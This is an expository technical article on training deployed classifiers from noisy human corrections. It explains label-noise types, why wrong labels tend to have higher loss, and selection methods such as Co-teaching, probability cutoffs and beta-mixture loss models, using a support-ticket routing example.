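# Learning from noisy human corrections in streaming deployment: small-loss filtering, label correction and their limits

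## Human corrections as training data, and the ways they can be wrong

Developers can improve a machine-learning model after its release by training it on human corrections. A person who disagrees with the model's prediction supplies another answer, and later training treats that answer as the truth. Some of these answers are wrong, and usually nobody checks them, so the training method needs a way to select which corrections to learn from. Research on this problem draws on learning with noisy labels, which developed around fixed datasets containing mistakes, and continual learning, which studies models that keep training as new data arrives.

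A software company might use a model to send each support ticket to one of two queues, "billing" or "technical". A customer writes, "You charged me twice after the update." The model gives "technical" a probability of 0.9 and "billing" 0.1, perhaps because most past tickets containing the word "update" were about faults, so it sends the ticket to the technical queue. A staff member moves it to billing, and the system stores the text with both answers. Once there are enough such records, a training run adjusts the model's parameters so that "billing" becomes more probable for this text and, because the model generalises, for similar texts. If the staff member had been wrong, the mistake would have spread to similar tickets in the same way.

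The staff member's label, "billing," is a correction, which is a label that a person gives in place of the model's prediction. If the staff member had read the ticket and left it where it was, that would have been a confirmation.

Companies already run similar loops. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes a deployed classifier at SAP that sorts user comments by topic. Two human coders continuously correct it, and it retrains in batches on their labels. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Airbnb in which 40 support agents judged a language model's suggested replies while serving customers, over more than 5,000 cases. An automatic check for inconsistent or off-target examples removed 14.3% of the data before training the search components. It removed 34.5% before training the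 component that writes replies, which is a lot to discard from the work of trained staff, though not every rejected example was a human error.

### Labels, loss and margin

Here x is the text of a ticket, y is its true label (the queue the company's rules assign it to), and ỹ is its observed label (the queue a person chose). Label noise is any difference between ỹ and y. In deployment the system records ỹ but never y, so nobody can count the errors directly.

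A person reviewing a model's answer can accept a wrong one or change a right one, errors that *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) calls undercorrection and overcorrection. Overcorrections can be rare among all labels but still make up a large share of the corrections. In a hypothetical example, a model routes 950 of 1,000 tickets correctly, and staff review them all, catching 80% of the misrouted tickets and wrongly moving 2% of the others. They make 40 good corrections and 19 bad ones, so only 2.9% of the resulting labels are wrong, but about a third of the corrections are. If the model improves to 990 correct tickets and the staff's error rates stay the same, roughly 70% of the corrections are wrong. In general, when reviewers' error rates stay the same, a better model leaves fewer mistakes to catch, so a larger share of the corrections are wrong.

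Training uses a loss to compare the model's output with the observed label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p(ỹ | x), the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the observed label. For the double-charge ticket, the label "billing" has a loss of −ln 0.1, about 2.30, while a confirmation would have had a loss of −ln 0.9, about 0.11. Wrong labels tend to have a higher loss than right ones, and many methods for finding wrong labels build on this tendency.

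The margin is a closely related measure. A classifier computes a raw score for each class before converting the scores to probabilities, and the margin is the observed label's score minus the highest score of any other label. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to scores that differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, so the correction to "billing" has a margin of about −2.2. Every correction has a negative margin under the model that made the prediction, because that model scored another class higher. This makes corrections hard to filter, since a negative margin is also the usual sign of a wrong label.

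Error rates go into the noise transition matrix T. Its entry T_ij is the probability that people label an item of true class i as class j, so each row adds up to 1 and the diagonal holds the rates of correct labelling. For the two queues it might look like this:

| True queue | Staff choose "billing" | Staff choose "technical" |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Technical | 0.02 | 0.98 |

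Training can use T to allow for the errors. Li and Zhu (2024) give the adjusted loss in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*. It replaces the model's probability for class j with the sum over i of T_ij · p(y = i | x), which is the probability that a person would write j given the model's estimate of the true class and the error rates. But someone has to estimate T first, and using a single table for all tickets assumes that two tickets of the same true class are equally easy to mislabel.

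### Kinds of label noise

The simplest assumption is symmetric noise, in which errors fall evenly on all the wrong classes regardless of the item. With K classes and an error rate ε, the diagonal entries of T are 1 − ε and all the others are ε/(K − 1). A clerk whose mouse slips on one ticket in twenty, whatever its subject, produces symmetric noise. Published noise rates can overstate the share of wrong labels. Li and Zhu point out that some experiments draw the replacement label from all the classes, including the true one. With two queues, a nominal rate of 40% then makes only 20% of the labels wrong.

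Under pairwise noise, people mislabel each class only as one particular other class. With two queues, this is the same as symmetric noise. If the company adds "refunds" and "accounts" queues, the noise is pairwise when staff confuse billing with refunds, and technical with accounts, but never put a billing ticket under accounts.

Both are special cases of class-dependent noise, where the error rate depends only on the item's true class. In the table above, for example, staff misplace one billing ticket in ten but only one technical ticket in fifty. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, give the example of annotators who label wolves as huskies at about the same rate whatever the background or angle of the photograph.

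With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label also depends on the item itself, so T becomes a function T(x). Staff almost never misfile a ticket that reads "please resend my invoice", but they misfile many more of the long tickets that mention an invoice, a crash and a forgotten password. Zhu and colleagues give the example of blurry X-rays, which doctors misread more often than sharp ones.

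Real human errors are of this last kind, at least in the best-known test. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected labels from three paid online workers for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong, and 9% were still wrong after a majority vote. They then divided the images of each true class into five clusters of similar pictures and compared the errors across clusters. The pattern of errors differed far more than chance could explain (p of about 10⁻³⁶), whereas class-dependent noise would have produced the same pattern in every cluster of a class. Errors on support tickets are probably no less tied to content, although these workers were labelling small, blurry pictures, and doing so from scratch.

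Names for the types of label noise vary between authors. Some use the terms "noisy at random" and "noisy not at random", but not always with the same meanings. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) calls instance-dependent errors "noisy at random" and explains that another convention calls them "noisy not at random". Diochnos also separates noise from poisoning, in which an adversary picks the examples to corrupt.

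Finally, a systematic error is one that people repeat on the same kind of item, so it can be predicted from the input. Suppose the company's software locks an account when a payment fails, and its rules send such tickets to billing. Most staff don't know the rule, so when they read "I'm locked out", they choose "technical" nine times out of ten. A model can learn this pattern as easily as any other. Instance-dependent noise need not be systematic in this sense. The long, muddled tickets are mislabeled more often, but which of them get a wrong label, and which wrong label they get, may still be random.

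Much of the theory excludes this case by assumption. Under Massart noise, each item's chance of a wrong label may vary but stays below one half, so the most common label for any kind of item is the right one. The lockout tickets break that condition, and filters fail on consistent errors like these. Such errors also occur in practice. In the companion set that Wei and colleagues built from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, workers gave images of streetcars, shrews and pine trees one particular wrong label more often than the right one.

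### How a stream of corrections differs from a fixed dataset

Researchers developed most methods for handling label noise using fixed datasets, which a model can train on repeatedly. A stream of human corrections to a deployed model differs from a fixed dataset in four ways.

According to *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026), a streaming machine learning system processes each data point once, uses memory that grows more slowly than the stream, and must be able to predict at any moment. A method that judges a label by tracking its loss over fifty passes through the data cannot be used under these conditions. Many real systems are less strict and hold a small batch for a while, which lets them process a sample more than once, but rarely fifty times.

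The data also drift. Cossu and colleagues distinguish virtual drift, in which new kinds of input appear but the old answers stay valid, from real drift, in which the right answer to a familiar input changes. Tickets about a newly launched mobile app are an example of virtual drift. Real drift occurs when the company moves payment lockouts from billing to the technical team, which makes every lockout ticket the model was trained on a bad example. Real drift is harder for a filter to handle because staff who know the new rule repeatedly contradict the model's confident predictions, and a run of staff mistakes would look the same.

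People choose which outputs to correct. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports on an internal NVIDIA assistant that, much like the ticket router, sends employees' questions to one of seven specialised components. It handled about 2,000 questions a week. In three months users gave 495 thumbs-down, on about 2% of the questions, and only 26 of those turned out to be routing errors. In one, the router had sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. The paper describes the feedback as sparse, skewed towards complaints, unrepresentative and sometimes mistaken about what had gone wrong. A missing correction is therefore weak evidence that an output was right, since a ticket that nobody moved may be in the right queue or may never have been checked.

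The people who do check a model's answer see it before they give their own. Beck and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which a digit was wrong, about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, and 31% of those that required an understanding of the labelling rules to spot. Participants who had to type in the right value after rejecting a figure rejected fewer figures, so they let more wrong ones through but also rejected fewer correct ones.

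Every participant in that experiment saw a suggestion, so it does not show what the same people would have written without one. Beck and colleagues cite Fort and Sagot (2010), who found that annotators' errors are more systematic when they revise a machine's output and more random when they work unaided. If that carries over to the ticket desk, the lockout tickets have two sources of error: staff do not know the rule, and once the model has learned to answer "technical", they see that answer when they look at the ticket.

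### Forgetting, and the formal setting

Even when every label in a stream is right, a network that trains only on the new data tends to lose what it learned before. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) traces this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. *Forgetting in Language Models*, by Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), includes a small demonstration in which a language model learned four simple tasks on three-digit numbers one after another, and its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. The standard remedy is a replay buffer, a store of past samples that the system mixes into later training, but Marek and colleagues got the same protection from examples that the model generated itself.

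Replay also helps in live systems. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues found that retraining on old and new annotations together, rather than on new ones alone, raised the precision of document search by 8% on historical cases and 4% on recent ones. But if a wrong correction enters the replay buffer, the model trains on it repeatedly across successive runs.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback*, combine these pieces into one formal problem, which they call interactive continual learning. A model faces a sequence of tasks, each with its own main classes and a few classes from the others, so the tasks overlap. Each data point is a triple (x, ŷ, ỹ) of an input, the model's label and a person's label, which may be wrong. For the ticket about the double charge, the triple is (ticket text, "technical", "billing"). The data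 never include the true label y. New triples collect in a delay buffer of fixed size M, and the system updates the model each time the buffer fills. The goal is for the model to do well on all the tasks, including the early ones, at the end of the sequence.

The formulation can cover every case described so far because it does not specify how ỹ arises, but the experiments are narrower. Yang and colleagues had no dataset of real interactions, so they took two collections of correctly labelled sentences, replaced between 20% and 50% of the labels at random with others from the same task (symmetric noise), and treated the result as human feedback. Every sample therefore gets a label, whether or not a real user would have given one, and the label does not depend on the model's answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their filter is tuned to this kind of noise and may not handle biased or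 context-dependent errors, such as those in the lockout tickets.

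## Why wrong labels tend to have a higher loss

A sample's loss depends only on the probability the model gives its observed label, so a right label can have a high loss and a wrong one a low loss. Small-loss selection trains only on the samples with the lowest loss, assuming that their labels are right, so it relies on such cases being rare. Two arguments suggest that they often are. First, a network learns patterns that many samples share before it fits individual mistakes. Second, a network that has learned how people usually label a certain kind of item gives the usual label a high probability, and for most items the usual label is the right one.

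### Shared patterns first, individual mistakes later

If training goes on long enough, the loss falls close to zero on right and wrong labels alike, so it can no longer be used to tell them apart. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 classes, a network reproduced 95% of the random labels. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, but the error on new images climbed towards 90%, the rate for guessing among ten classes, as the share of random labels grew.

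The loss is more useful earlier in training. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training labels well, then fell as they fitted the random ones. In this later phase, called memorisation, a network fits individual training labels without learning a pattern that generalises. The share of images for which a tiny change to the pixels would change the prediction also rose sharply during memorisation, presumably because the network has to bend the boundary between classes slightly around each exception. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed memorisation more than the other techniques they tried and reduced accuracy on real data only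 slightly.

One of their experiments shows a limit of small-loss selection, though. They trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the data) from 100 different random starting points. On real data, the network classified many images correctly in nearly every run and many others wrongly in nearly every run. A high loss early in training can therefore mean that an item is hard, even though its label is correct. The double-charge ticket is an example, since its correct label had a high loss.

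In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) timed the process more closely. They trained a small network on MNIST with symmetric label noise for 200 epochs, repeated this ten times at each noise rate, and recorded the network's predictions after every epoch.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Mislabelled images classified by their true class at epoch 5 | Epoch by which the network predicts half of the wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
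|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 18 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 20 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 21 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 23 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5 the network predicted the wrong label for at most 3% of the mislabelled images. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12. Over the first ten epochs, Baygorrea and Gomes also measured the distance between the predicted probabilities and the observed label, which is closely related to the loss. This distance was larger for a randomly chosen wrong label than for a randomly chosen right one in 97.7% to 99.9% of cases. Handwritten digits are among the easiest data to classify, so these figures are probably close to a best case.

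The order in which a network learns right and wrong labels is less clear-cut when the errors form a pattern. In another set of runs, Baygorrea and Gomes used pairwise noise at a rate of 40%, giving each mislabelled digit the label of the next digit up. After one epoch the network already predicted the wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images. Very little of this was memorisation. The network had started to learn the error as a general rule, since it predicted the next digit for about a fifth of all the images, including those with right labels.

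Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, report an exception to the usual order. They trained networks to add numbers modulo 113, using the whole dataset for every update (full-batch training), and the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the right ones. In their explanation, L_c is the total loss on the right labels and L_n is the total loss on the wrong ones. A small training step reduces L_n by an amount proportional to ⟨∇L_n, ∇L_c + ∇L_n⟩, which measures how far the gradient of the wrong labels lines up with the gradient of the whole dataset. Dividing this amount by the number of wrong labels gives the average reduction per wrong label. If there are few wrong labels, this average can exceed the one for right labels, even though ∇L_c and ∇L_n partly conflict. With small batches, the effect weakens or disappears, because each step contains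 different wrong labels and fitting one batch's wrong labels generally doesn't help to fit the next batch's.

Liu and Lu also report the reversal on MNIST, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and only 2.86% of the right ones after the first epoch. After the second, it matched 6.47% of the wrong labels and 46.29% of the right ones. A network that picks the true class for 2.86% of images picks one of the nine other classes for the remaining 97.14%, so it would match a random wrong label about 97.14/9 = 10.8% of the time by chance. The arithmetic experiments do not have this problem, because a chance match among 113 classes happens less than 1% of the time. Most training uses small batches, so the reversal may rarely matter, but it could matter for a system that updates on a buffer of corrections all at once,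 which is closer to full-batch training.

### A two-stage theory of memorisation

Why should shared patterns come first? Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, gave an early proof for networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error. In their model the inputs form tight clusters, all the items in a cluster have the same true label, and only a limited share of the labels in each cluster can be wrong (up to a quarter if there are two classes). They split the difference between the observed labels and the network's outputs f into two parts:

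ỹ − f = (y − f) + (ỹ − y)

The part y − f is what the network still has to learn about the true labels, and ỹ − y is the label error. A small change to the weights moves the outputs for a whole cluster together, so gradient descent removes most of y − f within a few steps. Fitting ỹ − y is much harder because it requires different outputs for nearly identical inputs. Li and colleagues proved that to fit even one wrong label, the weights must move a distance at least proportional to δ/ε₀, where δ is the difference between the two labels and ε₀ bounds the distance between the two inputs. If training stops early enough, the network predicts the true label of every training sample, including the mislabelled ones. When they trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 and stopped early, the losses of right and wrong labels formed nearly separate groups with 30% of the labels randomised, but the groups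 overlapped with 50% randomised.

Their guarantee holds only while the weights stay near their starting point. In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) follow training until the loss converges, in a simplified setting with two classes. The true label y is +1 or −1, and each input has two parts. One is the signal, a fixed vector μ multiplied by y. The other is a vector ξ of random numbers, different for every sample and unrelated to the label. In a support ticket, the signal might be the words "charged me twice", and ξ would be the customer's name, the date and the chatty opening.

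People mislabel an item of class +1 with probability τ₊ and an item of class −1 with probability τ₋. Both rates are below one half and depend only on the item's class. The network is a two-layer convolutional network whose output f is positive when it predicts +1. It is trained by gradient descent on the two-class cross-entropy loss, log(1 + exp(−ỹf)).

The proof tracks how much the weights have absorbed of each part of the input. Call γ the strength with which they respond to the signal, and ρᵢ the strength with which they respond to the random part of sample i. Averaged over the neurons, and up to a small error,

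- for a sample with a right label, ỹf ≈ γ + ρᵢ;
- for a sample with a wrong label, ỹf ≈ ρᵢ − γ.

The network fits a label when ỹf is positive. The signal and the memorised details push the output in the same direction when the label is right and in opposite directions when it is wrong, so the network fits a wrong label only if ρᵢ is larger than γ.

In stage I, γ grows faster than every ρᵢ because all the samples share the signal, while only sample i contributes much to ρᵢ. The flip rates are below one half, so the right labels outweigh the wrong ones in the signal's gradient. The theorem also requires the signal to be strong enough, relative to the random part and the number of samples, for γ to grow faster. At time T₁, the end of the stage, the network predicts the true label of every training sample, so it fits all the right labels and none of the wrong ones.

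Stage II starts because the network has little left to learn from the correct labels. Each sample contributes to the gradient with size 1/(1 + exp(ỹf)), which shrinks once the network fits the label and stays large until then. The mislabelled samples therefore have increasing influence on each step, and their ρᵢ keep growing. By the time the training loss converges, ρᵢ exceeds γ for a constant fraction of the mislabelled samples, and the network reproduces their wrong labels while still classifying the correctly labelled samples correctly.

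Han, Huang and colleagues prove that the error on test data is then at least 0.5 · min(τ₊, τ₋). With flip rates of 0.3 and 0.2, for example, at least 10% of test predictions are wrong. The bound depends on unusual test data. Each test input reuses the random part of some training sample, with fresh randomness added, to imitate misleading background features that recur in practice. A new ticket from a customer whose last ticket was misfiled might be an example. The bound does not cover tickets whose incidental details are all new.

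Their result on sample selection is the most direct support for small-loss filtering. At T₁, every right label has a loss of at most log 2 and every wrong label a loss of at least log 2, so one threshold separates them. Log 2, about 0.69, is the loss of a label to which the network gives a probability of one half. With two classes, filtering at this threshold therefore keeps the labels that match the network's predictions. If training stops at T₁, the test error is at most exp(−d/(C′n)), where n is the number of samples, d the length of each part of the input and C′ a constant. This bound is very small because the theory requires d to be larger than roughly n².

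Nobody can calculate T₁ for real data. Han, Huang and colleagues suggest stopping training when accuracy on held-out data peaks, and the held-out labels may not need to be clean. Baygorrea and Gomes tried this rule using 1,000 held-out MNIST images with the same symmetric noise as the training set. Test accuracy was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points lower than at the best possible stopping point for noise rates from 20% to 60%, and 2.0 points lower at 80%. They also tested Label Wave, an existing method that needs no held-out data and stops training when the share of training predictions that change from one epoch to the next reaches its first minimum. The better of its settings did about as well.

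A bigger difficulty for deployed systems is that the theorem covers a network trained from small random weights on right and wrong labels together, and the network's losses separate the two only at the right point in training. Every correction to a model already in use contradicts that model's prediction, so it has a negative margin, which with two classes means a loss above log 2. Applying the threshold to those losses would discard every correction, right or wrong.

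Han, Huang and colleagues tested for the two stages in a simulation with 100 samples and 10% of labels flipped, and in a standard image network trained on the aeroplane and car pictures from CIFAR-10 with 20% flipped. In both, accuracy on the wrong labels first dropped and later climbed. The image network relied on wings and outlines early in training and on bits of background later. They say their analysis does not cover errors whose rate depends on the item, and that they do not yet know whether the stages persist in deeper networks with more modern components.

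### The loss of a network that cannot memorise

Now suppose memorisation is impossible because the network trains on an endless supply of fresh samples. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, worked out when wrong labels would still have a higher loss. They assume that every item x has one true class, f*(x), and that the noise is class-dependent. If the network gives class k the probability p̂_k(x), its expected cross-entropy on item x is

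−Σ_k p(ỹ = k | x) · log p̂_k(x).

This is smallest when p̂_k(x) = p(ỹ = k | x), that is, when the network outputs the frequencies with which people choose each label for such an item. Under class-dependent noise these frequencies depend only on the item's true class, so the ideal network's output is

p̂_k(x) = T_{f*(x)k}.

For each item, the model outputs the row of the noise transition matrix T for the true class f*(x). It does this without being given T or the true classes. The loss on an observed label ỹ is therefore −log T_{f*(x)ỹ}.

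Suppose the staff in the ticket router example make more mistakes than before. They send 70% of billing tickets to billing and 30% to technical, and 80% of technical tickets to technical and 20% to billing. For every billing ticket, whatever label it received, the ideal network outputs 0.7 for billing and 0.3 for technical. For every technical ticket, it outputs 0.2 for billing and 0.8 for technical. The losses are as follows.

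| Staff chose | True queue | Probability the network gives the observed label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Billing | 0.7 | 0.357 |
| Billing | Technical (wrong label) | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| Technical | Technical | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Technical | Billing (wrong label) | 0.3 | 1.204 |

Misfiled tickets have a loss more than four times as high as correctly filed tickets with the same label, whether staff filed them under billing or technical. Any loss threshold between 0.357 and 1.204 would separate the right labels from the wrong ones.

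The general results rest on diagonal dominance, which means that the diagonal entries of T, the rates of correct labelling, are larger than the other entries in the same row or column. Gui and colleagues show in Lemma 2, which concerns the rows, that the ideal network's most probable class is the true class for every item if and only if T_ii > T_ij for every i and every other class j. People can therefore be wrong more than half the time, as long as they choose the true class more often than any single wrong one. With ten classes and symmetric noise, this holds as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong.

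Theorem 1 requires each diagonal entry of T to be the largest in both its row and its column. Suppose samples x₁ and x₂ have the same observed label ỹ, which is right for x₁ and wrong for x₂. Their losses are −log T_ỹỹ and −log T_{f*(x₂)ỹ}, respectively. Both entries are in column ỹ, where the diagonal entry T_ỹỹ is the largest, so x₁ has the lower loss.

Dominance in the rows guarantees dominance in the columns when there are two classes, but not when there are three. Suppose staff send billing tickets to billing, technical and accounts with probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and technical tickets with probabilities 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The network would still put both kinds of ticket in the right queue, but among tickets filed under billing, the misfiled technical tickets would have a lower loss (0.80) than the correctly filed billing tickets (0.92). The theorem also doesn't cover comparisons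 between samples with different observed labels, which is one reason to rank losses separately for each observed label.

No real network is ideal, so Theorem 2 adds a tolerance. Suppose none of the network's probabilities differs from the ideal one by more than ε. The loss on the right label is then at most −log(T_ỹỹ − ε), and the loss on the wrong label is at least −log(T_{f*(x₂)ỹ} + ε). The order survives if

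ε < ½ (T_ỹỹ − T_{f*(x₂)ỹ}).

For both queues in the example, this is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, so wrong labels have a higher loss than right ones as long as every probability is within 0.25 of its ideal value. If the network's probabilities are off by at most 0.1, a right billing label has a loss of at most −ln 0.6 = 0.51, and a wrong one has a loss of at least −ln 0.3 = 1.20. For this order to hold in every class, ε has to be below half the smallest gap between a diagonal entry and the next largest entry in its column.

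Gui and colleagues tested these predictions on CIFAR-10, averaging each sample's loss over 120 epochs. When the errors were spread evenly over the classes, the losses formed two well-separated groups. Under pairwise noise at rates of 30% and 40%, which still satisfy the condition, right labels generally had the lower loss, but the groups were less distinct. Increasing the training data from a quarter of the dataset to a half, three quarters and all of it widened the gap and raised the selection precision, the share of selected samples whose observed label is true. This fits Theorem 2, since a network trained on more data should be closer to the ideal one.

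They left noise that depends on the item for future work, but part of their argument still applies to it. The step that gives p̂_k(x) = p(ỹ = k | x) does not require the noise to be class-dependent. With two classes and Massart noise, where every item's chance of a wrong label is below one half, the ideal network gives each right label a probability above 0.5 and each wrong label a probability below 0.5. The loss threshold is therefore log 2 again, but how far the network's probability can be off before a label crosses it varies a lot between items. On a ticket that staff misfile 2% of the time, a right label has a loss of 0.02 and a wrong one 3.91. On a muddled ticket that they misfile 45% of the time, the losses are 0.60 and 0.80, and an error of just over 0.05 in the probability is enough to put the label on the wrong side of the threshold. Staff usually misfile the lockout tickets, so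 on those the right label has the higher loss.

### Two arguments with different practical consequences

The learning-order argument is about when training stops, unlike the statistical argument, which is about the labels people give on average. The ticket example shows the difference. If half the tickets belong to each queue, the ideal network has an average loss of about 0.56 and cannot do better on fresh tickets, because it cannot predict which ones staff will misfile. On a fixed set of stored tickets, a large network can push the average towards zero by memorising the mistakes. Its outputs on those tickets then no longer resemble the rows of T, and the gap in loss between right and wrong labels closes.

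On a small fixed dataset, further training eventually removes the gap in loss between wrong and correct labels, so the losses are most useful early on. With a constant supply of new samples, further training brings the network closer to the ideal one and should make the losses more reliable. A stream that uses each correction once is closer to the second case. A replay buffer moves it back towards the first, because reusing corrections lets the model memorise wrong labels.

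## Rules for selecting small-loss samples

A network's loss only ranks samples. To select a training set from this ranking, a method must specify when filtering starts, whether to score a sample by its current loss or its record over many epochs, where to set the cutoff, and what to do with rejected samples. Published methods differ most in the cutoff, which largely determines how many correct labels they discard along with the wrong ones.

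### Keeping a set share of each batch

Many methods follow a rule from Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*. They train two networks that choose samples for each other. A single network can also use the rule to choose its own samples, although they expected that to cope less well with heavy noise. At every step the network computes the losses for a small batch and trains only on the share R(t) with the lowest losses, where

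R(t) = 1 − τ · min(t/t_k, 1).

Here t is the epoch, τ is the share of samples the rule eventually discards, and t_k is the epoch at which it reaches that share. Han, Yao and colleagues used batches of 128, set t_k to 10 and set τ to the noise rate, which they assumed they knew. With 45% of the labels wrong, R(5) = 1 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.775, so the network trains on about 99 samples from each batch at epoch 5. From epoch 10 onwards, R is 0.55, so it trains on about 70 samples from each batch.

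The rule discards few samples at first because a network that has learned little cannot rank samples well and has not begun to memorise wrong labels. An average batch contains 58 wrong labels and 70 right ones. At epoch 5, even a perfect ranking would leave 29 wrong labels among the 99 samples kept. From epoch 10, the rule keeps 70 samples from every batch, which matches the number of right labels only on average, since the number of wrong labels per batch has a standard deviation of nearly six.

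The exact timing seems to matter little. On MNIST with 45% pairwise noise, Han, Yao and colleagues tried nine combinations of t_k and the shape of the decline, and eight of them gave a test accuracy between 87.3% and 88.4% (the ninth gave 75.6%). The value of τ matters a lot, as their MNIST results show:

| τ as a multiple of the true noise rate | Samples kept per batch at 45% noise | Accuracy, 45% pairwise | Accuracy, 50% symmetric | Accuracy, 20% symmetric |
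|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 | 66.7% | 75.9% | 94.9% |
| 0.75 | 85 | 77.9% | 82.0% | 96.3% |
| 1 | 70 | 87.6% | 91.3% | 97.3% |
| 1.25 | 56 | 97.9% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| 1.5 | 42 | 69.5% | 79.4% | 99.4% |

It is safer to set τ slightly too high than slightly too low. If τ is too low, wrong labels stay in the training data at every epoch and the network eventually memorises them. Setting τ 25% too high improved accuracy in all three cases, probably because the ranking is imperfect and a stricter cutoff removes more of the wrong labels. Setting it 50% too high was harmful under heavy noise, where it left only 42 samples per batch, but not at 20% noise, where it left 90.

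Gui and colleagues suggest estimating the noise rate by checking a small random group of samples by hand. If a supervisor at the ticket desk rechecks 200 corrections and finds 60 wrong, the noise rate is 30%, give or take about six percentage points. But that figure soon goes out of date. In the earlier example, an improvement in the model raised the share of wrong corrections from about a third to roughly 70%. A τ of one third would then be less than half the true rate, which is worse than the case in the first row of the table.

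The right τ also depends on which labels the filter ranks together. Before the model in that example improved, only 29 of the 1,000 confirmations and corrections were wrong, so a filter over all of them would discard 2.9%. If it ranked them by the deployed model's loss, all 29 discarded labels would be corrections, because with two queues every correction has a higher loss than every confirmation. Only 19 corrections were wrong, however, and the ten misrouted tickets that staff had confirmed would stay in the training data.

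### A fixed cutoff on the probability

A method can avoid estimating the noise rate by ignoring every sample whose observed label gets a probability at or below some cutoff c. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, do this with a Piecewise-zero Loss, which is zero when p(ỹ | x) ≤ c and the usual −log p(ỹ | x) otherwise, so these samples have no effect on the weights. They explain that the filter needs a warm-up because a randomly initialised network's outputs are unrelated to the labels, so filtering from the first step would discard many correct ones. In their tests, one epoch of ordinary cross-entropy before the switch worked best. The cutoff still needs tuning, which they did separately for each dataset.

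Their other proposal, Blurry Loss, is −p^γ log p, where p is the probability of the observed label and γ sets how strongly the loss discounts difficult samples. When p is below e^(−1/γ), this loss falls as p falls, so training lowers the label's probability further. With γ = 1, the threshold is about 0.37. The correction on the double-charge ticket had a probability of 0.1, so training with this loss would make "billing" even less probable, although the correction was right. Pellegrino and colleagues designed both losses for finding errors in fixed datasets, not for updating a model on labels that contradict it.

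### Fitting two curves to the losses

The losses themselves contain some information about the noise rate. If right and wrong labels form two humps, the sizes of the humps show how many of each there are. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, divide all the losses by the largest so that they lie between 0 and 1, then describe them as a mixture of two distributions:

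p(ℓ) = λ_r · p(ℓ | right) + λ_w · p(ℓ | wrong).

The weights λ_r and λ_w are the estimated shares of right and wrong labels. The fitting procedure, expectation–maximisation, alternates between two steps. It first computes how likely each sample is to belong to each hump, given the current curves, and then redraws the curves from the means and variances of the samples, weighted by those probabilities. Ten rounds are enough. Bayes' rule then gives each sample its own probability of having a wrong label:

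p(wrong | ℓ) = λ_w · p(ℓ | wrong) / p(ℓ).

Suppose 70% of the labels are correct, and that at a loss of 0.3 the curve for correct labels has a height of 1.33 and the curve for wrong labels has a height of 0.42. The probability that a label with this loss is wrong is 0.3 × 0.42 / (0.7 × 1.33 + 0.3 × 0.42), or about 12%. If the heights at a loss of 0.5 are 0.11 and 1.97, the probability rises to about 88%. A method can discard samples whose probability is above a chosen threshold or, as Arazo and colleagues do, use the probability to decide how much to trust each label.

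The mixture uses beta distributions because the losses of correct labels cluster near zero with a tail on one side, which a symmetric Gaussian fits badly. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, switching from Gaussian to beta distributions raised the ROC-AUC by around five points. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random wrong label is ranked as more suspicious than a random correct one. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) applies the same mixture, after several warm-up epochs, to text classifiers, which are closer to the ticket router.

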